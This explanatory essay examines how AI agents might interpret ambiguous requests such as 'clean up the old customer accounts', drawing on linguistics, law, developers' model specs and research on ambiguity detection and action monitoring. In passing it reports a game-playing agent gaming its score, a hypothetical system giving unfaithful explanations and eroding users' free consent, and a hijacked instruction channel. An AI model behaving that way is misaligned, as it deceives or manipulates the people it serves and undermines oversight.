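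Not everyone has followed the order. Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence in the older sense. An agent reading the term in December 2026 would therefore need to know who wrote it as well as when. The agent can look up the order's date and definition, whereas vectors reveal an ordinary shift in meaning only after people have used the new meaning in a lot of writing.

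### Standards that move while people judge

A person's standards can change without their saying so or even noticing. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this happening to nine practitioners using a tool that helped them write automatic checks for language model outputs and asked them to grade samples. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones when they met failures they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model had produced. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

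Some apparent changes in what a request means may come from the user filling a gap in her standard rather than changing it. When Ana first decides what should happen to closed accounts with unpaid invoices, she isn't reversing an earlier decision. Her standard has changed only if she now rejects a case she would once have accepted. An agent that sees only her latest correction can't tell which has happened. But if her standard has changed, some of the accounts she approved last year are no longer good examples of what she wants.

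A study of nine people using one tool can't show how far standards move in a year. The stable answers in the experiments on concepts suggest that standards don't change much on their own over short periods. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, looking at results changed people's standards. If that holds for delegated work, Ana's standard is most likely to shift just after she has reviewed the agent's work.

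The chatbot users in the study by Zhu and colleagues tended to keep their habits of phrasing. If she does the same, she could go on typing "Clean up the old customer accounts" long after "old" has come to mean something else to her.

### When AI changes what a word applies to

Sometimes the agent itself causes the change. Suppose Ben defines an inactive account as one with no login for twelve months, and the agent logs into every account once a month to check that it works. After a year, no account counts as inactive, however long its owner has been gone. Ben still means accounts whose owners have stopped using them, but his definition no longer identifies them.

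In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that something similar will happen to the values that developers try to build into AI systems. The argument has three premises: facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose; human values conflict, and no common scale can rank them; and any fixed description of values will fit badly in the new situations that AI systems create. Spizzirri claims that the known remedy for each problem depends on something that one of the other two rules out. For example, developers can keep conflicting values as separate goals instead of ranking them, but that works only if the goals keep their meaning, which the third premise rules out. Developers are caught in this trap once the process that a specification governs can no longer revise it.

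The third premise concerns meaning, and Spizzirri gives two examples. Developers train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it actually reached its answers. "Transparency" can now mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the system may provide only the first. Similarly, "consent" at first means that a user explicitly approves an action. Then the system builds a relationship with users, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval is still explicit, but it may not be freely given.

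People have always been able to give plausible explanations that weren't their real reasons, and to talk a trusting friend into signing something. This makes it hard to accept Spizzirri's claim that the distinction between the two kinds of transparency didn't exist when developers wrote the original description. It seems more accurate to say that approval and free choice usually went together, so nobody had to say which one "consent" required. On this view, AI changes how often people approve something without choosing it freely, but the meaning of "consent" was already unsettled.

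This also weakens the claim that collecting new preferences won't help because people will express them in the old vocabulary. People can use old words to draw new distinctions, as Spizzirri does when describing these cases. A user can say, "I agreed, but only because it had been so kind to me for months." Developers would have to ask the right question, and a form with one box for "approved" wouldn't record the answer.

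Spizzirri also doesn't measure how often words change in this way. The experiments cited are about AI agents pursuing goals their developers didn't want, which can happen without any word changing its meaning. A more direct test would be to have people judge the same cases of consent before and after a year of living with a persuasive assistant.

Even if these objections are correct, the original definition of a term in an instruction may stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. Suppose Ana tells an agent to get customers' consent before it reopens their accounts. When she wrote this, customers read an email and clicked a button. Now the agent chats with them for weeks before they click the same button. The agent satisfies the definition she had in mind, but she may no longer think a click shows what she wanted to know. The same can happen to any instruction that an agent stores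 and applies later without checking it again.

### Whether agents keep meanings stable

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed until the model is replaced, so one might expect agents to use words more consistently than people do. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*. They compared the first eight weeks of MoltBook, a discussion site where all the participants are AI agents, with eight weeks of the English-language forum Reddit and nineteen years of PTT, a Taiwanese forum.

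The agents invented words that spread. More than 521 of them were soon using "crustafarian", their name for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the site. But the vectors moved about twice as far from one period to the next on MoltBook as they did on forums used by people. The average cosine distance was 0.226 on MoltBook, 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT. The words near "crustafarian", for example, came to be about religion in general. Differences in topic don't explain the gap, since the vectors moved much less than on MoltBook even in the forums that Lin and colleagues matched by subject.

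Lin and colleagues also measured whether a word that changed more than usual in one period tended to do so again in the next. The average correlation, where 0 means no such tendency, was 0.622 on PTT, 0.313 on Reddit and 0.167 on MoltBook. The PTT and Reddit figures were higher than would be likely if the weeks were in random order, but MoltBook's was not. Lin and colleagues suggest that people build up conventions that constrain later changes, while agents generate their words anew each time from a fixed model.

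MoltBook was brand new, however, and a new human forum might be just as unsettled. Lin and colleagues therefore examined the first eight weeks of a young Reddit forum about programming with AI. Its correlation was only 0.082 but, unlike MoltBook's, differed significantly from random order. They take this as a sign that age isn't the whole explanation. But a significant result for one forum and a non-significant one for the other don't establish that the forums differ, and the human forum's correlation was lower than MoltBook's. The human forum's vectors also moved by 0.461 per week, twice as much as the agents' did. Lin and colleagues set this aside because the forum was growing very fast. That is reasonable, but it leaves no clear evidence that new communities of agents are less stable than new communities of people.

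The agents on MoltBook also had no lasting memory of earlier conversations. Whether agents with such a memory would settle on shared meanings is an open question. It matters to any company whose agents pass work to one another, because if one agent labels a group of accounts "the old set" in April, another may take the label to mean a different group in June.

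## Choosing which meaning the agent should act on

So far, the right result has been whatever the principal wanted when making the request. That is a natural standard, but there are others, and someone has to choose one before an agent can infer what a request means. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values. A slightly different list of five is more useful for interpreting requests. An agent could act on the literal words, the speaker's intention, what a reasonable hearer in its place would understand, what the person would want if informed, or the norms of the role it fills.

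### The literal words

An agent that follows the literal words is predictable, and anyone can check its work. If Ben writes "Delete every account with no login since 1 January 2025", an auditor with the login records can tell whether the agent obeyed. Following the literal words also stops the agent from reading its own ideas into a request. A company that lets an agent refund customers up to $50 doesn't want it to decide that $80 would also be fine.

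The usual objection to taking requests literally is that people rarely want exactly what they ask for. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Gabriel also cites an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Ambiguous requests pose a simpler problem, because their literal words fit more than one outcome.

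People overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word, as the experiments on concepts showed, so Ana may not know which of her words needs explaining. This weakens one defense of the literal standard, that people would learn to write better instructions if agents held them to their words. The defense works better for limits than for goals, because someone who sets a spending cap has usually thought about the number, and an agent that treats the cap literally will seldom do much harm.

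### The speaker's intention

People delegate work to get what they want, so it seems obvious that an agent should try to do what they mean. Gabriel notes that an agent able to understand intentions would also know what people leave unsaid, for example that it shouldn't destroy property while running an errand.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea into a definition in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it thinks someone likes them, but the person prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted. An agent that destroys Ana's customer records after an honest misunderstanding is also aligned by this definition, so intent alignment is not enough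 for Ana, who also needs the agent to succeed in doing what she wants.

Some critics argue that there is often no coherent intent to follow. Every instruction in ordinary language leaves something open, and so does every answer to a clarifying question, so the agent eventually has to use its own judgement. It must then predict how people would settle trade-offs they have never faced, and notice when they would regret getting what they asked for. An agent that did this well enough would in effect be working out what people would want after full reflection, which alignment researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. The critics argue that any agent that fell short of this would eventually get something important wrong.

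Defenders of intent alignment reply that, in the usual sense, it covers only short-term intentions. The agent follows an instruction as the person meant it, which doesn't assume that people have consistent long-term plans. Critics answer that the agent must still know whose intention it is acting on, which it may not if, for example, a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries the instructions.

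Ana's request suggests that both sides are partly right. She clearly intends the agent to archive closed accounts, even if her deeper values are confused. But she has no intention about closed accounts with unpaid invoices. The critics have therefore shown that an agent can't decide everything by following its principal's intentions, but not that intention is incoherent. Such gaps in intention will matter more as agents take on longer tasks, because they will meet more situations that their principals never considered.

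Ana's past behaviour could supply some of the missing information, but Gabriel warns that many goals can explain the same behaviour. If Ana archives closed accounts every March, she may want shorter lists for her sales staff or be preparing for an audit. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

### What a reasonable hearer would understand

Under this standard, the agent should do what a sensible, well-informed person would take the request to mean, given everything the agent knows. This divides responsibility fairly, because the principal bears the risk of an unusual meaning that nobody could have guessed, and the agent is at fault if it overlooks evidence it had. Developers can also test this standard more easily than the principal's intention, by showing several people the same messages and files and asking them what the principal wants.

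But reasonable people disagree about what words mean. If half would archive the accounts and half would delete them, the standard doesn't give an answer. If 90% would delete them, it gives the wrong answer for Ana, who would have to explain herself more than other people just because she uses a word in a less common way.

The second problem shrinks as the agent gets to know Ana. A reasonable hearer who had seen her use "clean up" to mean "archive" five times would expect her to mean it again. With enough evidence, a reasonable hearer's interpretation usually matches what the speaker meant. The two still differ when the evidence is misleading, for instance if Ana approved a deletion last year without reading the report.

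### What the person would want if informed

People often make requests because they believe something false. Ben, for instance, doesn't know that some customers who never log in still order by phone. If he knew, he would want to keep their accounts. Gabriel uses the term "informed preferences" for what people would want if they were rational and informed. Judged by those preferences, an agent that deletes the accounts has let Ben down, even though it followed his intention.

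An agent that acts on informed preferences risks replacing the person's decision with its own prediction. If Ben tells the agent to delete an account and it refuses because it predicts he would keep it if he were better informed, he can't easily prove that prediction wrong. Gabriel points out that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so the agent has to correct the preferences it does observe, and somebody must decide what counts as a correction. Even a well-informed person can also want to harm themselves or somebody else.

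The agent could avoid that last problem by serving people's interests, meaning whatever is objectively good for them, but this moves even further from what they asked for. A better reply is that the agent can use its prediction to decide what to tell Ben instead of what to do. It can mention the phone customers and let him choose. This keeps most of the benefit when Ben can answer, but doesn't help when he can't.

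### The norms of the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment, because they leave out much of what people mean by values such as kindness, and because some values may have no common scale on which to trade them off. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

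People often use roles to interpret requests. If a manager tells an accountant to "make the figures look better for Friday", a good accountant improves the layout of the tables and doesn't invent revenue. The accountant doesn't need to guess what the manager privately wants, because inventing revenue isn't part of the job even if the manager wants it. This standard therefore protects investors and customers, whom the other four standards protect only if the principal cares about them.

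However, the norms of an AI agent's role are unclear. Accountants have professional bodies, exams and a long record of disciplinary cases, while a general-purpose assistant has none of these. If nobody holds the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for, the developer will probably write the norms alone. Gabriel asks who has the right to choose any set of values, and the same question applies here. The problem is partly solved when agents do work that already has norms, as they often do. An agent that manages customer records can follow the rules for people who do that job, even if the norms for a general-purpose assistant are unsettled.

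### Ana and Ben under each standard

Adding a few details to the example shows where the five standards give different answers. Suppose the agent's developer has published a glossary that defines "clean up" as "move to the archive" and an "old" account as one with no login for twelve months. Ana writes in a thread about the sales team's lists, and the agent has archived closed accounts for her before. Neither she nor the sales team knows that the archive now erases everything after 90 days. Ben is new and sends the sentence with no context. The company doesn't let staff permanently delete customer records without a second signature.

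| Standard | Ana's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| Literal words, using the glossary | Archive inactive accounts | Archive inactive accounts |
| Speaker's intention | Archive closed accounts | Delete inactive accounts |
| Reasonable hearer | Archive closed accounts | Unclear, but probably not permanent deletion |
| Informed wishes | Store closed accounts somewhere that keeps them | Delete inactive accounts, except those of phone customers |
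| Norms of the role | Archive closed accounts | Get a second signature before deleting anything |

Following the glossary gives Ana and Ben the same result, which neither wants. For Ana, three of the other standards give the same result as each other, because she has left plenty of evidence and archiving breaks no rule. For Ben, no two standards give exactly the same result. The choice of standard therefore matters most when the principal gives few clues, is mistaken about the facts, or asks for something that other people have a say in.

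A developer can combine several standards. The agent could aim at the speaker's intention, and the developer could judge its guesses by what a reasonable hearer would have understood. Role norms and explicit limits could restrict what it does, and a prediction about informed wishes could prompt it to speak up. This combination fits Ana's and Ben's requests better than any single standard does, but it leaves hard cases, such as an explicit limit that the principal would obviously want to waive in an emergency.

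### How the law handles the same problem

Courts have long combined some of these standards. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise rules that American judges have developed case by case. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a human agent has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on the principal's words and conduct. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, that meaning applies, however odd it is. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the expression as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The relevant understanding is the one the agent reasonably has when deciding how to act, which may be long after the principal gave the instruction.

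The agent should therefore act on the speaker's intended meaning when that is known, and otherwise on the meaning a reasonable hearer would understand. A human assistant who knew that Ana meant "archive" couldn't defend deleting the accounts by citing a dictionary. If Ben gave no sign that he meant "delete", an assistant who archived the accounts would probably have acted reasonably.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) covers two parties who deal as equals. If both attach the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. If they attach different meanings and only one party had reason to know what the other meant, the other's meaning governs. If neither party is more to blame, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

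In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a Swiss company ordered frozen chickens from an American seller and received older birds, fit mainly for stewing. The buyer sued, saying that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for frying. Judge Henry Friendly considered the parties' cables, the practices of the poultry trade, the government's grading rules and the price. The buyer had agreed to pay 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, so a seller supplying young birds would have lost money. The buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrow sense, and did not.

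An agent could use the same kind of evidence. If Ben gives it ten minutes and no storage budget, he probably doesn't expect it to copy two million records into an archive.

*Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) is the classic case in which neither party's meaning is adopted. The parties agreed on a sale of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay", but two ships called *Peerless* were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer said he meant the October ship, and the seller sent the cotton on the December one. The court ruled for the buyer without giving reasons. Lawyers have usually taken the case to show that there is no contract when the parties mean different things and there is no reason to prefer either meaning.

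A court can rule that two merchants have no contract, but that solution would be little use to Ana once an agent had deleted her accounts. Contract law also assumes that the parties have separate interests and can each protect their own, whereas an agent isn't supposed to have an interest of its own in what "clean up" means.

Agency law is a closer match, but it mostly decides who bears a loss after something has gone wrong. A human assistant has a reason to be careful, because they can lose their job or have to pay damages. The commentary to the Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so responsibility for an AI agent's mistake has to fall on some person or company. A widely used model may also misread "clean up" for thousands of principals on the same day, whereas a human assistant who makes the same mistake harms one employer. The legal rules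 are therefore a better guide to what counts as a reasonable interpretation than to how much care an agent should take before acting on it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Last year's version (OpenAI, 2025) gave an example close to Ana's, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and ask questions where appropriate.

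OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases people didn't foresee, where they most need its abilities, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own.

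OpenAI's answer to the second danger resembles the reply about Ben's phone customers. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think it over. But it shouldn't act on a predicted change of heart before it happens. Mowshowitz also describes an expanded discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

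Under the new Spec, preferences that a model infers from context never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). If the agent has archived closed accounts for Ana three times and she now writes "Delete the closed accounts", it should delete them instead of archiving them. The model also shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

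Role norms also matter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care as one of the Spec's five core values, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. OpenAI has since let users explicitly override the rule on side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

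Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request and the standards people don't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. But it shouldn't assume too much about what they "really" want, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

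For instructions from businesses, Anthropic treats a sensible new employee as the reasonable hearer. Suppose an airline uses Claude for customer service and tells it not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict flight delays. Claude should interpret the instruction the same way, even though out of context it looks like an order to withhold useful information.

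Both companies reject pure literalism, but neither lets the model act on what it thinks people would want if they knew better. Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bank details example has this weakness, because nearly everyone would want the agent to check. Ben's request is harder because the agent has to decide whether "clean up" is unclear enough to justify a question, and an agent that confidently misreads it won't see a reason to ask. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the published rules show how the company wants its agents to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave.

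### Words that a model should perhaps not settle

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that choosing a standard can be the wrong response to some words. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussions in which people would normally work out what the term means. For example, a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model may pick one of these and confidently name a candidate, so the manager believes that there was a correct answer and that the model found it.

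Fairness raises the same problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models told to give "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups. Some people consider that fair, but on another view, fairness sometimes means taking those differences into account.

People settle the meaning of contested words too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when models do it. Models are cheap and always available, so the way they interpret words spreads widely. People may be more likely to treat a model's answer as final than to argue with it. And institutions usually have procedures for such decisions, which models lack. An American judge, Kevin Newsom, once asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which mattered in an insurance dispute. It answered yes, though models have given the opposite answer to other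 prompts. A judge has to give reasons for choosing one definition and the losing side can appeal, but the chatbot's answer had no such safeguard until Newsom supplied one.

The argument applies less to Ana and Ben. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude terms that clearly have one correct sense in context, and "clean up" has one for Ana because she has already decided what she means. The hiring manager may not have decided what "qualified" means, and even if they have, the applicants and the rest of the team also have a legitimate interest in the answer.

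Sometimes the agent can keep an ambiguous word without choosing a meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that diplomats deliberately write open clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same text. An agent summarising a treaty that promises "fair" access to a river can repeat the word. Replacing "fair" with "equal" might start the argument the diplomats had avoided. An agent that operates a dam on the river has to choose a meaning, because it must release a particular amount of water to each country.

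Hiring is more like the dam. Suppose the manager has 200 applicants and can interview ten. The agent ranks everyone separately by productivity, leadership and teamwork, and four people are in the top ten on all three lists. It could put those four forward and show the manager who would fill the other six places under each definition of "qualified". This still partly chooses a definition, because requiring a place on every list favours all-rounders over someone who is outstanding in one respect. Refusing to rank anyone isn't neutral either, because the manager might then read only the first thirty applications.

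Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to select one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when this causes one of the harms they describe. The need to act therefore narrows their argument without refuting it. An agent that has to apply a contested word can still tell the manager which meaning it used and what would change under another, and leave the final choice to someone accountable for it.

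They also describe a way to find the cases that need a person to decide. In a content moderation system, a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. This works well if such cases are rare. But in another experiment they cite, a panel of models disagreed in 85% of scenarios when applying a principle about what benefits humanity. If a company sent every such disagreement to its staff, the staff would have to make most of the decisions.

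## Finding the readings a request allows

An agent can apply any of these standards only if it notices that a request has more than one reading. If it considers only deleting the accounts, it will never compare that with archiving them.

One way to find the readings is to list the ways of understanding the request, write down the end state each would produce, merge those with the same end state, and drop any that no plausible principal would want.

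### The accounts request, step by step

The list comes from going through the request phrase by phrase. "Clean up" can mean archive, delete or merge duplicates. "Old" can mean closed, unused for a year or opened long ago. "Old customer accounts" can be customer accounts that are old, or accounts that belong to old customers. This already makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, before anyone considers that "old" can also mean elderly. Suppose the company has 400 closed accounts and none of the people who closed them has another account. Five of the readings are:

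| Reading | End state |
|---|---|
| Archive the closed accounts | 400 accounts have moved from the live system to the archive |
| Archive the accounts of former customers | The same 400 accounts have moved to the archive |
| Delete the accounts unused for a year | 900 accounts no longer exist anywhere |
| Merge duplicates among the accounts opened before 2015 | 150 pairs of records have become single records |
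| Delete the accounts of elderly customers | Customers over 70 no longer have accounts |

The first two readings mean the same thing, although they group the words differently. The last is grammatical, but a manager is unlikely to want it. That leaves three readings for the agent to weigh against what it knows about the person.

The description of an end state has to cover everything the principal might care about. If the agent compared only the effects on the live system, archiving the closed accounts and deleting them would look identical. The description also has to use current data, because the top two readings would lead to different end states as soon as a customer with two accounts closed one of them.

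The agent can also merge readings that differ only in details the principal doesn't care about, such as the name of the archive folder. But it needs to know something about the principal to tell which details those are. The folder name would matter if Ana's backup software looked for a folder with a specific name.

Computational linguists have had to reduce much longer lists of readings. Words such as "every", "a" and "not" can take effect in different orders, so a sentence with several of them can have many readings. In the texts studied in *Computing Relative Normal Forms in Regular Tree Languages* (Koller and Thater, 2010), sentences had about three million readings on average. "Every student did not read a book" has six. One is that there is a particular book that no student read. This implies another reading, that each student left some book unread. Koller and Thater kept only the weakest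 readings, those that don't imply any of the others, which cut the average to 4.5.

Keeping the weakest readings is a cautious way to draw conclusions from a statement, but for a request it is more useful to compare the results of acting on each reading. "Send every former customer a survey" can mean that everyone gets the same survey or that different people may get different ones. If the company has only one survey, the agent will send the same emails either way.

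When readings do have different end states, the agent can't count the job as done just because the result fits one of them. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* makes a similar point with the question "Does the butcher have kidneys?" If an ambiguous sentence were true whenever any of its readings was true, the answer would always be yes, since butchers have kidneys of their own.

### Sampling plans and measuring their spread

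Researchers have tried to automate this search by having a model produce several solutions and checking whether they agree. Much of this work is on code. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) groups programs that give identical outputs for every valid input. Nobody can try every input, so *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs the programs on one fixed set of inputs and groups those whose outputs match. An agent could do the same with its plans, but it would have to run them on a copy of the customer database because some of them delete accounts.

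Each cluster's share of the plans then serves as its probability. Suppose a model writes ten plans for the accounts request, of which six archive, three delete and one merges duplicates. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = (0.6 × 0.737) + (0.3 × 1.737) + (0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 1.30 bits

The entropy would be 0 bits if ten plans all had the same end state, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two end states. ClarifyGPT, a system that asks users questions before it writes code, treats any request with entropy above zero as ambiguous.

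Entropy doesn't measure how different the end states are. Ten plans split six, three and one among three folder names would also give 1.30 bits, unless the agent had merged them. *Using Semantic Distance* therefore adds a measure of how far apart the clusters are. With a suitable measure, a split between archiving and deleting would count for more than a split between folder names.

### When all the plans agree

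This method's main weakness is that it measures the model's uncertainty rather than the variation in what people mean. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the entropy of the meanings a request could have separately from the entropy of the model's output. Suppose 60% of managers mean "archive", 30% mean "delete" and 10% mean "merge duplicates". The entropy of their meanings is 1.30 bits. But if the model always deletes, its ten plans have an entropy of zero, so the model gets no warning that Ana means something else.

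*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models repeatedly give the same wrong answer. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

That task came from a set of 378 short programming problems. Richter and Papadakis also used versions of these problems that had been deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had three models each write ten programs per problem. Depending on the model and the version, all ten programs behaved identically for 50–73% of the altered problems. All ten behaved identically and were wrong for 23–55% of the altered problems, compared with 10–16% of the original problems.

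A wrong program can result from poor coding or from a misreading. On a harder set of competition problems, the models were often consistently wrong even with the original descriptions, and removing information from them made almost no difference. The increase on the short problems is therefore better evidence of misreading than the totals.

Taking more samples helps somewhat. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original short problems, the share with identical wrong programs fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. To be 95% confident that a model has less than a 1% chance of producing a different result, a developer needs about 300 identical samples, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even 300 identical samples would show only what the model is likely to do, and Ana could still mean something else.

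Plans can also differ when a request needs no clarification. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. When several answers were acceptable, the models' answers varied and the measures showed more uncertainty for correct answers. When a detail was missing, the models usually chose one interpretation, and the measures showed less uncertainty than they did for wrong answers. The measures again became less reliable in a small check with the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

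### Readings the model wouldn't think of

A developer can look for missing readings by asking the model to plan for different kinds of user. A sales manager might want shorter lists, a privacy officer less personal data, and a database administrator fewer duplicates. Plans for these three people would probably cover all three remaining readings of the accounts request. But they wouldn't show how common each reading is, and the model could be wrong about what privacy officers want.

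It is better for the developer to ask real people what they themselves would mean by the request, rather than what they think others would mean, because the experiments on concepts found that people are poor at guessing how many others agree with them.

A user's history can also add readings. If Ana restored some accounts last spring after an agent deleted them, archiving belongs on the list of possible readings even if all ten new plans involve deletion. For someone new, like Ben, the agent could look at the corrections his colleagues made after similar requests.

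### Asking the model whether a request is ambiguous

Asking the model directly takes less computation. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) describes giving a model a list of the kinds of ambiguity to look for and having it rate a request's ambiguity from 1 to 10. But a model that can recognise ambiguity when asked about it may not act on it when it isn't asked.

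Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because there are several film versions. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another. They recognised between 15% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but when answering, they asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of them. GPT-4.1, for example, recognised 75.5% and asked for clarification on 0.3%.

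The recognition figures overstate how well the models detected ambiguity, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 did this for 51.8% of the clear questions and Qwen2.5-7B for 63.3%, close to the 68.0% of ambiguous questions that Qwen2.5-7B recognised. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

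The study also counted a reply that covered several readings as a plain answer if it didn't ask a question. Naming the actress in each version of *Annie* may be more helpful than asking which film someone means. An agent can't do the same with Ana's accounts, because it can't both keep them and permanently delete them.

Most models asked for clarification even less often when Su and Cardie gave them relevant Wikipedia passages. This is a concern for agents, which often have many documents available. All ten models are now old, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is a reason to make checking for ambiguity a separate step, with a rule for what the agent does next.

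### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent may have low confidence because a task is difficult or because the request is unclear. It should take more care with a difficult task and ask a question about an unclear request, but a single confidence score doesn't show which problem the agent has. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent give two scores.

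At each step, the agent reasons about the situation and then rates its uncertainty about the request. A score of 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent explains this score, proposes an action, rates its confidence that the action will help, and explains that rating. If its uncertainty about the request is at least 0.5, it must ask for clarification instead of acting. It keeps all the scores and explanations for later steps.

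For the accounts request, the agent might give a request score of 1 because "clean up" could mean several things, and an action confidence of 0.9 because it can archive accounts. If Ana had asked it to archive the accounts of everyone who shares an address with the owner of a closed account, the scores might be 0 and 0.4, because the request is clear but badly formatted addresses would make it hard to carry out.

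Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the requests. Using the two scores instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 score from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for household tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. The models varied widely, with GLM-4.7 asking for clarification on 83% of the incomplete shopping requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%.

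Across these and three other sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev argues that the extra questions use up reasoning the agent needs for the task. The average fall is small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

The rule makes the agent act on its doubts, but only those it already has. If the agent is sure that "clean up" means "delete", it will score the request 0 and carry on.

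### Tracing an action back to the request

A separate program can instead check whether anything the user said supports the action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents one that examines each action that would change something, before the agent carries it out. Provenance is the record of where something came from.

The program uses a language model to make three checks:

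1. **The tool.** It checks whether the chosen tool suits the current part of the agent's plan. If a user asks to request $30 from a friend, a tool that sends money fails.
2. **The details.** It looks for the source of each value in the user's request or in the results of earlier actions. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The check skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
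3. **The alternatives.** It asks whether the available information supports more than one action. The prompt for this check leaves out the agent's proposed action, so that the model doesn't simply justify it.

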